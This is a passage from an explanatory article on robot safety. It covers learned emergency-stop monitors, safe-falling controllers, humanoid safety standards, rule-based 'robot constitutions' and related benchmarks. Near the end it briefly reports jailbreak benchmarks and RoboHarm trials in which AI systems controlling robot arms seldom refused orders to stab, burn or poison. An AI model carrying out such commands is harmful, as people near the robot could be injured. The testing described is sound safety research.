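This V, unlike the V of reachability analysis, describes a particular fallback controller, which may be far from the best. A better controller makes more states stoppable without changing the robot's body, but it also makes the old estimates of V out of date.

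The probability matters because nobody can choose when an emergency happens. A person may walk in, a radio link may fail or an operator may press the button while the robot is mid-stride. With a continuously updated estimate of V, the operator could judge whether pressing the button now would leave the robot in a safe state.

### What PRISM predicted

Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate V, using a method they call PRISM. Their Unitree G1's only job was to take an object from a conveyor cart, walk to another area and release it there. They put a simulated robot in the exact state recorded at a moment in a run of this job, then triggered the stop. They labelled the state unsafe if the simulated robot fell or hit anything, and safe if it reached the neutral pose.

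Most moments in a run are easy to classify, so labelling them all wastes computing time. PRISM first trains the network on three runs. In each later round, it adds three runs and samples more densely where the network tends to be wrong. Unlike Feng and colleagues' search for gaps, PRISM samples only states that occur during the job.

When recording runs on the real robot, the team used an augmented-reality headset to overlay virtual surroundings on the real scene. The simulator checked for collisions with the virtual objects, so the robot could collide with them without breaking anything.

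The table compares PRISM with even sampling along each run. The real-robot tests used five runs that the network had not seen.

| Test | Sampling | Labelled states | Unstoppable states flagged | Stoppable states passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | PRISM, 54 runs | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Simulated runs | Even, 30 runs | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Simulated runs | Even, 54 runs | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |
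| Real runs | PRISM, 33 runs | 4,099 | 94.1% | 70.0% |
| Real runs | Even, 20 runs | 4,169 | 88.7% | 82.2% |
| Real runs | Even, 33 runs | 6,820 | 93.3% | 77.3% |

PRISM used about 40% fewer labels than even sampling of the same runs and detected nearly as many unstoppable states, or slightly more on the real runs. It also did better with an equal number of labels, but in that comparison it drew on more runs, and their greater variety may explain part of the advantage.

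On the real runs, PRISM caught most of the dangerous moments but raised many false alarms. Suppose the robot cannot stop safely at 350 of 1,000 moments, about the same share as in the training data. The monitor flags 329 of them and misses 21. It also flags 195 moments at which the robot could have stopped safely, so more than a third of its alarms are false. Sun and colleagues consider this caution desirable because a missed danger is far worse than a false alarm. That is reasonable for a warning light that an operator watches, but the robot would seldom finish its job if every alarm stopped it automatically.

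The designers can shift this balance. In a separate simulation test, the most cautious setting flagged 99.4% of unstoppable states but passed only 62% of stoppable ones. The team compares the 99.4% figure with an industrial reliability level. A middle setting classified about 94% of each kind correctly.

The states in the "real runs" came from the real robot, but their labels apparently came from simulated stops. The 94.1% therefore measures how well the network predicts the simulated outcome of stopping from real states, not how often a physical G1 stays upright when somebody presses the button.

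### Most bad stops were collisions

In simulation, a failed stop was typically a collision rather than a fall. The robot's legs stayed in place, but its upper body hit something as the arms returned to the neutral pose. The fallback controller balanced well but had no information about the surroundings, so it would move an arm through the conveyor cart to reach its final pose. The predicted danger was low while the robot walked steadily and rose sharply while it picked up or put down the object.

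This result suggests that, on a familiar floor, a capable balance controller can deal with much of the risk of falling, which is the usual explanation for why walking robots are hard to stop. The robot then has the same problem as the Cruise car, in that its standard manoeuvre is right in most situations but wrong in the current one.

The monitor's reliability still depends on the floor. When the team raised the friction in simulation, the share of unstoppable states grew from 30.5% to 36.8%, and the monitor detected only 74.7% of them, compared with 88.8% before. The number of unstoppable states it missed rose from about 34 to 93 per 1,000 states. Sun and colleagues suggest that the feet can no longer slip a little during a hard stop, so the robot tips over the edges of its feet instead. Lowering the friction had much less effect, and the monitor still detected 86.5%. A new rubber mat could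 therefore make the home robot's emergency stop less reliable, and the owner would probably not suspect it.

Whoever receives an alarm also has to know how to respond. Sun and colleagues propose that the robot could stop automatically when V falls below α. But a low V means that a stop is likely to go badly, so α must be high enough that the robot stops while a stop is still likely to go well. Close to the cart, it may be better to draw the arm back first and stop a second later. In the CMU Robotics Institute's account, Sun gives a similar example of an operator moving the robot to a less risky place when someone is working beside a conveyor belt.

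Delaying an emergency stop is hard to accept, because someone whose hand is in the gripper can't wait for a better moment to stop. A more promising remedy is to give the fallback controller information about the robot's surroundings, or several final poses to choose from. Sun and colleagues suggest using the failures the monitor finds to improve the fallback, and adding a second controller that first steers the robot back to a state where it can stop safely.

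### If it can't stop, how should it fall?

In some states, a robot has no good way to stop. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) proposes Safe-Stop, which combines a learned stopping policy with two learned estimators of whether stopping is still possible. One estimator learns from the outcomes of the policy's attempts to stop, and the other from the reachability recursion applied to the robot's physical state. The robot attempts the stop only if both estimators indicate that it can succeed. Otherwise it goes into a *damping* fall.

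Damping is a way of collapsing slowly. A motor controller normally computes the torque for each joint as

τ = K_p (q* − q) − K_d q̇

where q is the joint's angle, q* the target angle and q̇ the speed at which the joint turns. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward its target, and the second like thick oil that resists movement. In damping mode, K_p is practically zero. With the spring gone and the oil still there, the robot sinks to the floor instead of dropping.

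Requiring both estimators to agree makes the robot less likely to attempt a stop that cannot succeed. If each estimator wrongly approves 5% of the states from which the robot cannot stop safely, and their errors are independent, both will approve only 0.25% of those states. But their errors probably overlap, because both estimators model the same robot and the same stopping policy. If the overlap is complete, the figure stays at 5%.

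Wrong refusals add up across estimators. If two estimators each wrongly reject 5% of stoppable states and their errors are independent, the robot gives up in almost 10% of those states. In PRISM, a false alarm causes a needless warning or stop. In Safe-Stop, it makes a robot that could have stayed upright lie down on whatever is beneath it, so a more cautious setting is not always safer.

Once a fall is certain, a robot can do better than damping. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network to predict unavoidable falls and a second to control the robot on the way down. To obtain examples, they disturbed a simulated G1 in 81,920 runs with pushes, slips, trips, delays, sensor noise and wrong physical parameters, up to three at a time. The second network then learned from a reward that penalised hard contact. A blow to the head or hands counted 1,000 times as much as one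 to the shins or shoulders, and a blow to the torso, thighs or elbows counted half as much. Other penalties protected the joints and motors.

The team compared four ways of falling in more than 5,000 simulated falls. The force and torque figures are averages of the peak values from each fall.

| Response to the fall | Contact force | Joint torque | Contact with head or hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 99% |
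| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 402 N·m | 82% |
| Damping | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

Meng and colleagues emphasise that SafeFall reduced contact force by 68.3% and torque by 78.4% in simulation, but those figures compare it with a robot that keeps trying to walk as it hits the floor. Against damping, the more realistic alternative, the reductions are 59% and 57%. On a real G1, the team measured impulse, which is force added up over time. Its peak over 100 milliseconds was 286 N·s with SafeFall and 367 N·s with damping, a reduction of 22%. This improvement is useful but much smaller, and because impulse is a different measure from peak force, the real test does not confirm the simulated percentages.

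The real robot also fell while running at 3 m/s and stepped off a 30 cm platform. It learned to brace itself with its elbows and turn its hands upward, out of the way. But the system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. Meng and colleagues exclude stairs, where a fall would probably do the most damage in a home.

### Protecting the robot or the person

SafeFall's reward has no term for what the robot lands on. The policy sometimes twists the waist by 180 degrees, which a human body can't do, and puts out its arms to absorb the impact. Both movements make sense on an empty floor, but if a person is nearby, an outstretched elbow is one more part of the robot that could hit them.

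The remaining forces are also high. A contact force of 1,279 N is about the weight of a 130 kg object, and more than 25 times the 50 N limit for the weakest class of industrial robots. The force on a person would differ because a floor is harder than a body, but such a fall is still not gentle.

The prediction also gives bystanders little time. At the setting that Meng and colleagues highlight, the warning comes 0.41 s before impact. A person already walking away at 1.6 m/s would cover 0.66 m in that time, about half the robot's height. A more sensitive setting gives 0.70 s, but more of its alarms are false, and a false alarm brings a stable robot to the ground.

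The predictor raised false alarms in 0.06% of stable states at the first setting and 0.16% at the second. It runs 50 times a second, so even the lower rate would mean almost two false alarms a minute if they were spread evenly. They almost certainly aren't, since the team measured the rate on runs full of deliberate disturbances and saw no false alarms when gently pushing the real robot. Still, a rate per state is little help in estimating how many hours a home robot would walk before a false alarm made it throw itself down.

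Some methods act before a fall is certain. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) trains a single policy to prevent falls, soften those it can't prevent and get up again. CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently* describes BFM-Zero, a learned controller. Its developers wanted to eliminate the violent flailing they had seen in other humanoids that lost their balance. When one of them pushed a robot using this controller, it ran a few steps and recovered. That is much better than flailing if the robot has enough room, but in a kitchen it might run into somebody.

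FAITH, the learned filter that made a G1 fall away from protected regions, is closer to what a bystander needs. Combining it with SafeFall would mean teaching the robot to weigh breaking its own hand against bruising a person. The designer would have to choose the relative weights, and SafeFall's factor of 1,000 for the robot's own head and hands shows how much that choice can affect how it falls.

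Padding works without prediction, and it is the only protection discussed here that still works when the battery, motors and software have all failed. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) tested a humanoid with soft protective material by cutting its power while it danced and in the middle of a forward flip. Its designers also trained the robot to turn as it fell, so that the padded parts hit the ground first. In repeated trials of these controlled falls, the robot suffered no structural damage. Padding can also soften a blow to a person, but it does not reduce the weight of a 40 kg robot.

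### Digit 5 and the unfinished standard

Companies have begun to design robots around these limits. In September 2026 the American company Agility Robotics presented Digit 5, a humanoid designed to work near people without a fence. When its sensors detect a person, the robot walks around the person, stops or sits down. The response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects, according to Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi (quoted by Tangermann).

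Sitting is a sensible way to deal with the problem of balance. A robot close to the floor can't fall far, so a later power cut releases much less energy. But the robot needs time to sit down. If a person walking at 1.6 m/s comes round a corner 2 m away, the robot has 1.25 s to detect them, choose a response and lower itself before they reach it, possibly while holding a box that weighs up to 23 kg.

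The commercial reason for removing the fence is floor space. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) quotes Agility's business chief, Daniel Diez, as saying that a warehouse can't put 150 robots behind plexiglass walls measuring 10 by 20 each. If he meant feet, the enclosures would take up about 2,800 m². The article also reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation. Because the earlier Digit robots had to work behind barriers, those hours provide a lot of evidence about whether the robots can do their jobs but very little about whether people can safely walk among them.

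Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Digit 5, due to ship in 2027, will still come with an emergency stop, a hand-held device that stops a robot at once. Agility's partner FORT Robotics also offers systems that make the robot aware of people beyond the reach of its own sensors. These could help at corners, where a sensor on the wall can detect someone before the robot can.

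A simpler solution is to avoid legs. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and more dangerous near people than comparable wheeled machines. A robot with a wide, heavy base and a low centre of mass stays upright when its power is cut, so a factory with level floors may have no good reason to accept the extra risk of legs. A home robot has a better reason to use them if it has to climb stairs.

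No published standard yet sets requirements for stopping an industrial robot that has to balance. According to the ISO proposal for one, the standard for industrial robots leaves out the risks of mobility, the one for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the one for service robots does not cover factories. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft in June 2025. By mid-2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation (stage 30.20), and more stages remain before publication. The German standards body DIN lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it in Europe.

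The draft covers robots on legs or wheels in workplaces that keep the public out, and it excludes homes. A planned second part will cover fitting such robots into a particular workplace. China may move faster on standards for humanoids in general. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a government draft that aims for at least 100 by 2028, including some on safety.

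### How independent is a learned stop?

Any such standard will have to account for emergency stops that work differently on a humanoid than on the bolted arm. On the arm, pressing the button applies the brakes and cuts the power. On a humanoid, it overrides the task policy but starts another policy, which is often learned too, so how well the robot stops depends on how well that second policy performs.

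This weakens the main argument for safeguards, that they are independent of the policy, but does not defeat it, because the skill of stopping can be separate from the task. Engineers can freeze the fallback controller while the task policy keeps learning. The degree of separation varies between the systems. PRISM's fallback controller does not depend on the task, but its monitor works for only one task in one place. Safe-Stop reports that both its stopping policy and its estimators transfer to other tasks without retraining.

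Meng and colleagues tested the separation by replacing the walking controller with one with a very different gait. The falling policy still worked without retraining and halved the contact force compared with damping. The fall predictor, which determines when the robot should switch to the falling policy, did not transfer, and the team had to retrain it. A company that sends its home robots a new gait would therefore have to retrain and retest this part of the emergency stop before the robots start walking that way.

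## Can designers list every hazard in advance?

Protections depend on what their designers foresee, so a filter can work perfectly and still let through an accident that nobody had defined as a failure. SafeFall's designers trained it on pushes, slips and trips because they had thought of those dangers. SHIELD keeps a walking robot away from obstacles but does not protect it from falls.

### One override for a helicopter

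Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that such lists would eventually become impossible to complete. Their starting point is a robot helicopter that learns to fly. Its designers can add a hard-coded override: whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground, a fixed sequence takes over from the policy and spins the propellers to gain height. The argument continues in four steps:

1. The override works because only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand.
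2. As learning systems act more independently and in more complicated surroundings, they can fail in more ways.
3. For a system that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, designers are unlikely to foresee every failure.
4. Such a system therefore needs a more general way to avoid harm while it explores.

Even the helicopter would benefit, they add, because a general method would spare engineers from designing special rules for each machine.

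The third step is a prediction about human foresight, and the paper supports it with examples rather than data. In one, a cleaning robot experimenting with ways to mop puts the wet mop into an electrical outlet. In another, a robot meets a pet for the first time and tries to wash it with soap. Both hazards are obvious once somebody mentions them, but a team focused on floors and detergents could easily leave them off its list.

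The helicopter example also gives a partial answer. A gust, a worn motor and a bad policy can all bring the helicopter too low, and one override rule about height handles all three, so designers don't need to list the causes. A short list of hazards is enough when many different mistakes lead to the same measurable state, but not when a robot can do harm in many unrelated ways.

### Separation needs less foresight

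Designers don't have to list the mistakes that the box-moving arm could make inside its fence, so the 2016 argument is much stronger against overrides than against separation. The bounded exploration that Amodei and colleagues recommend also needs no list. For example, if a drone explores high above the ground, a person or another policy has time to rescue it whatever it tries.

A force limit needs little foresight either, because a single number covers a collision whatever caused it.

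The argument becomes serious when a robot has to share space with things it could harm. A home robot, for example, has to touch the cup it carries, and it can't put the dishes away from behind a fence.

### Dangers that depend on meaning

Many dangers in a home do not show up as a short distance or a high force.

| Action | What the distance sensor measures | What the danger depends on |
|---|---|---|
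| Carrying a full cup over a laptop | 30 cm of clear space | The cup is open, and liquid ruins electronics |
| Handing someone a knife blade first | The same gap as handle first | Which end is sharp |
| Putting bleach beside the cooking oil | Two bottles standing upright | What the bottles contain |

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use the term *semantic safety* for common-sense limits of this kind, which they consider too numerous to list. For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to a person with a nut allergy. The peanut case is especially hard for a robot because even a perfect camera image of the plate and the person would not show the allergy.

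The number of cases to check grows quickly because the danger often lies in a combination of objects. A home with 300 kinds of object has 44,850 possible pairs and about 4.5 million possible groups of three. Nearly all are harmless, but a designer who wanted a complete list of hazards would have to consider each one. People instead rely on general rules such as "Keep drinks away from electronics," which covers hundreds of pairs.

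General rules have exceptions, though. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot told to pick up a chainsaw and cut the leg off a table. That may be a reasonable instruction for a demolition robot, but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table.

Designers could avoid lists altogether by penalising the robot for changing anything it doesn't need to change. Amodei and colleagues found several difficulties with this idea. If the penalty compares the room now with the room at the start, the robot has a reason to resist changes that people make, such as setting the table. If it compares the room with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, somebody has to define "nothing", and a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

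"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers a penalty on influence, which would discourage a robot from bringing a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water there. This example is similar to that of the cup and the laptop. But one well-known measure of influence depends on how many outcomes an agent can choose between, so a button that cuts off power to a million houses counts for only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. To make the penalty reflect the size of the harm, designers would again need to know what matters to people.

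### Learning what a spill looks like

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a safety filter for failures that are easy to see but hard to model. Its main example is a robot handling an open bag of Skittles. A spill is obvious in a photograph, but nobody has usable equations for how the soft bag, its contents and the gripper move together.

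The filter has three learned parts:

- The *world model* compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a *latent state*, and predicts how these numbers will change after an action.
- The failure classifier scores each latent state. It learns from images that people have labelled as safe or failed.
- The value function applies the reachability recursion to these scores, so it estimates how bad things will get even if the robot acts as well as it can.

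The value function learns from the world model's predictions, so training it causes no further spills. When the robot is operating, the filter predicts the latent state that each proposed action would produce. If that state's value is too low, a learned safety policy acts instead.

The team first tested the method on a problem with a known answer, in which a simulated car moves at constant speed and has to steer around a round obstacle. The filter used images and the car's heading, and it classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a learned filter that received the car's exact position. It wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe. Its safety policy prevented a crash in 240 of the 250 starting states where a crash was avoidable.

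In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not to topple them, so a rule about distance would not have worked. The team compared its filter with a safety critic of the type Srinivasan and colleagues had developed, running each 50 times.

| Filter | Lifted without toppling | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
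|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent-space filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The new filter toppled blocks in 10 runs, compared with 18 without a filter. With so few runs, part of that difference could be luck. It is clearer that the critic is sensitive to its threshold, since a small change made the arm abandon most attempts. In one recording, the blocks had fallen by step 28, but the new value function already indicated at step 14 that it was too late to save them.

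The third test used a real robot arm and bag. For training, the team recorded 1,000 sequences of random movements, 150 safe lifts and 150 lifts that spilled sweets. It then applied the filter to a policy that had learned, from demonstrations with the opening sealed, to lift the bag by the wrong end. Without the filter, this policy spilled something in 11 of 15 attempts, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled something in 4, and in 3 of those only a single Skittle fell out. A well-trained policy dropped one Skittle in 15 attempts both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

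The same filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. But it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer and hold sweets of different weights. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder represented the M&Ms bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the world model mispredicted how they would move.

This method shortens the list considerably, because the designer has to name the bad outcome, a spill, but not every movement that could lead to it. But somebody still has to think of the outcome and collect examples of it. The world model can protect only against outcomes that it can predict, so its training data must include some failures, and each new type of failure requires a new value function. Researchers can safely spill sweets 150 times to collect examples, but they would not let a robot scald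 children for the same purpose.

Safety training has the same limitation for *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. *SafeVLA* (2025) trained one with constrained reinforcement learning. In simulated homes, the total violation score was about 84% lower than with the best earlier method, and the robot completed slightly more tasks. But the designers had to decide beforehand what counted as a violation, such as disturbing a collection of fragile objects.

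### Rules in plain language

Another approach uses the large amount of text people have already written about things like bleach, knives and laptops. Large AI models have learned from much of it. Sermanet and colleagues recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and answers in text, can now apply a rule written in English to a camera image.

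Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a set of such rules a *robot constitution*. Engineers place it at the start of the model's instructions, and the model then checks whether a proposed action breaks a rule. In one example, the model is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. It rejects the instruction as a fire hazard, proposes turning off the stove first and cites the rule it applied. Engineers can read and change that rule much more easily than the numbers inside a safety critic.

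An earlier robot constitution was written by hand, and so had the problem that Amodei and colleagues had described. The new method generates the rules automatically:

1. A program picks an ordinary image from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks.
2. A vision-language model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes the picture.
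3. The vision-language model invents situations that fit the picture, writes good and bad instructions for each, and adds rules that would prevent the bad ones.
4. The program combines and condenses the rules into a constitution.

The same process produced some of the questions in the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of test questions about which instructions are undesirable. Others came from hospital injury reports. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the question is whether he should forget to use the guard. The full collection contains about 2.9 million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140, all in the part reserved for testing.

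With the best generated constitution, the model agreed with people on 84.3% of the test, more than with human-written constitutions or none. Automatically revising the rules raised agreement for one constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%. Longer and more specific constitutions held up better when the underlying model was disposed to cause harm, whereas a short rule such as "do what is best for humanity" leaves nearly everything to the model's judgment.

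Disagreement on almost one question in six is not an accident rate, because the questions concentrate on difficult situations and "undesirable" covers preferences as well as dangers. The more basic limit is that the method relies on a model instead of a designer to identify hazards. A hazard that is in neither the model nor the hospital reports will produce no rule. Hospital reports describe how people injure themselves with slicers and chairs, but they contain few accidents in which a 40 kg robot lowered itself onto someone's foot.

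### What the newest scores measure

The second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, covers part of that gap. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues test whether models recognize, for example, that a box may be too heavy to lift or that a child should not be given a cup of hot coffee. The new version adds operating limits modelled on the standards for industrial robots, and videos of accidents as they develop.

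*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, reports that all the leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke the limits in at least 30% of cases. The models understood danger better from text than from video. Small models that can run on the robot itself scored lower than large ones in a data centre, which is a problem if the robot loses its internet connection during a job.

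Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model followed safety instructions and detected nearby people better than its predecessor and other leading models. It plans a robot's steps and leaves the movements to another model. In their tests, it stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and let it resume work only when the area was clear.

Timing remains difficult. When the model had to find the moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was right 91.3% of the time and off by 0.96 seconds on average. If coffee flows at 50 ml a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late adds 48 ml, enough to overfill many cups.

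*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. These abilities are more useful than recognising particular hazards. A robot that asks about an unfamiliar bottle, for example, does not need a rule about bleach. But an overconfident model may not recognise that the bottle is unfamiliar. Amodei and colleagues also pointed out that a robot may have too many questions for people to answer, or need the answers too quickly.

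Other tests examine whether people can misuse a robot. Google DeepMind released another benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, on 10 November 2026, the same day Parada (2026) announced its newest robot model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to make a model ignore its rules. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them. The remaining 0.5% still matters for a robot that strangers can talk to. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, someone who tried 200 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

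Results on real arms were much worse with other models. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the RoboHarm benchmark, in which researchers repeatedly told three AI systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to carry out five dangerous tasks with two-armed robots. In 300 trials the systems explicitly refused 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were evenly distributed, that model refused that task every time, and all other combinations of model and task produced two refusals in 280 trials. The count does not show how often the arms completed the dangerous tasks, since a robot can also fail through clumsiness. But it does show that a model can control an arm without applying what it knows about dangers such as stabbing.

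The most dangerous systems may also be missing from hardware tests. *LEASH* (2026), which tests a protective layer for robots that use general-purpose AI models as planners, left GPT-6 Luna out of its physical experiments because the model had moved the robot arm unpredictably in preliminary trials. This was sensible, but it means the physical results cover only models the researchers considered safe enough to run.

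### Protection beside the written rules

Google has combined written rules with other safeguards on its own robots. In 2024 its researchers described AutoRT, which used AI models to propose tasks for a fleet of mobile robots in office buildings. A hand-written constitution required the models to reject tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The robots also stopped automatically when the force on their joints exceeded a threshold, and a person with a physical cut-off switch kept every active robot in sight.

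The backups indicate that the designers were not prepared to rely on the rules as the last protection against injury. They do not prove that the rules were bad, since engineers also add backups to components they trust. Google DeepMind has continued to use backups. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about danger before acting and can trigger separate low-level systems, for example to avoid a collision. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. It says the models are designed to stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

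The terms of use in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) go further and prohibit customers from using its robotics models for safety-critical work, including work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Read literally, that would rule out a robot that carries boxes past children, and probably one that carries wineglasses.

The cheese comparison also assumes that several layers can stop each hazard. If three independent layers each miss 10% of dangerous actions, only 0.1% get through all three. But a gripper that sets bleach down beside the cooking oil doesn't exceed any force limit or come too close to anyone, so only the written rule and the human supervisor can prevent the mistake. If nobody is watching, the rule is the only layer, and 10% of such mistakes get through. AutoRT's force stops protected well against collisions, but if its constitution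 missed a hazard that depended on what an object was, only the supervisor, who could recognise the object, could catch it.

### Restrict the use until the list is complete

Standards engineers can accept the 2016 argument that nobody can list every hazard of an open-ended job and still reject its conclusion. They can reply that the manufacturer should narrow the job until its hazards can all be listed. The industrial standard already works this way, by excluding the public and requiring a risk assessment for each application. AutoRT's ban on sharp objects and appliances also narrowed the job.

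The manufacturer could limit the home robot to carrying closed parcels of up to 5 kg on one floor, and leave the unpacking to the resident. That removes the open cup and the bare knife from the list of hazards. The remaining hazards are mostly falls, collisions, pinched fingers and dropped parcels, for which engineers already have measurements and limits.

A restriction works best when the machine's construction enforces it. Software that has to reject open containers must first recognise them, and it may miss a transparent glass of water. A robot with a lidded tray instead of hands can't offer anyone a knife, whatever its policy has learned, but it also can't open a cupboard.

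The standard for robots outside factories is ISO 13482. The current edition, from 2014, covers personal-care robots, while its replacement covers service robots in homes and businesses. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists the new edition as a final draft that entered the approval phase in July 2025. The draft includes conditions for physical contact between people and robots and information on the reliability of safety functions. DIN's *Robotics* (2024) describes an earlier draft as the counterpart to ISO 10218 for robots that provide services instead of manufacturing goods.

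Service robots have a much wider range of users than industrial robots. According to an ISO working draft on requirements common to both fields, service robots can be for people of any age or ability.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology-policy researcher in South Korea, doubts that the revision solves the problem. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee says that the draft requires manufacturers to identify hazards, assess risks and consider how people will use the robot. Related guidance also mentions unpredictability and wrong decisions by the robot. But the standard sets no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise from the way people and robots affect each other. A manufacturer can therefore follow the procedure carefully and still produce an incomplete list.

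Lee also rejects restricting home robots the way factories restrict theirs, because homes normally contain children, visitors, pets and clutter. In Lee's view, a robot that is safe only among healthy adults in standardised rooms would not be a domestic humanoid.

This objection about usefulness applies more to some restrictions than to others. A household can limit its robot's tasks, and loses little by never letting it carry knives, but it can't realistically limit who is present, because a child may run into the hallway at any time. Factories can limit both, which may be why an early trial of Gemini Robotics 2.5 took place in one. EconoTimes reports a 96% success rate for picking and packing in a pilot with Mercedes-Benz.

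Lee considers it a central hazard that people change their behavior because of the robot, and restricting the robot's tasks does not remove this hazard. A resident who sees the robot coming with a large parcel may step back to let it pass and fall down the stairs, even though the robot touched nobody and kept to its permitted job. An engineer could add this case to the list, but residents will also learn to lean on the robot, tease it or send it ahead into a dark room, and how they do so will vary from person to person.

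Any test of such behavior has to assume how a person moves. Lee points out that older adults, often the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard. If those groups treat a healthy adult's walk as normal, a robot could pass its tests and still be dangerous to a resident who needs several seconds to step aside.

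## Can a robot learn what is dangerous without causing harm?

If a hazard is missing from the designers' list, the robot may have to discover it, and the obvious way to discover that an action is dangerous is to try it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the simplest version of this dilemma the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes them beforehand, so no learning method can guarantee the right choice. Similarly, a home robot with no information about stairs cannot tell whether a dark doorway leads to the cupboard or down to the cellar.

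Most learning theory avoids the dilemma by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, for example because somebody resets the robot after each attempt. That assumption holds when the box-moving arm drops a box, which somebody can put back on the belt, but not when the arm crushes somebody's hand.

### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, worked out what can happen without that assumption. Their *agent* is a program that picks an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its *environment* is the rule that sets the probabilities of the next observation and reward. The agent must work in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including ones that never restart and ones whose behavior changes over time.

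The value V^π is the expected discounted reward from now on under policy π, on a scale where 1 means the maximum reward forever. V* is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class,

V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 with probability 1

Here h_t is everything that has happened up to step t. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the average gap over time shrink to 0. Both versions compare the agent with the best that is still possible from its current position. A robot that has fallen down the cellar stairs and broken therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

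The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, called "No Heaven", which is that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. *Inaccessible* means that, after some point, the agent never has a recognisable opportunity to cause the event with more than a negligible probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world machine that can no longer reach anything dangerous has usually lost much of its freedom to act.

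The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent has walked through the dark doorway 1,000 times and will never do so again, although it keeps passing the door.
2. Imagine an environment identical to the real one, except that the 1,001st walk through the doorway brings maximal reward forever. A computer could calculate this environment's probabilities, so it belongs to the class.
3. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it behaves the same in both. In the imaginary one it passes up a value of 1 again and again, which contradicts its guarantee. It must therefore keep trying every course of action, without end, for as long as the opportunity recurs.
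4. If a course of action has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to 0.

If ε is one in 10,000, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 attempts and a 0.005% chance of surviving 100,000. "No Heaven" matters in the third step because an agent that already received nearly maximal reward would lose nothing by ignoring the doorway.

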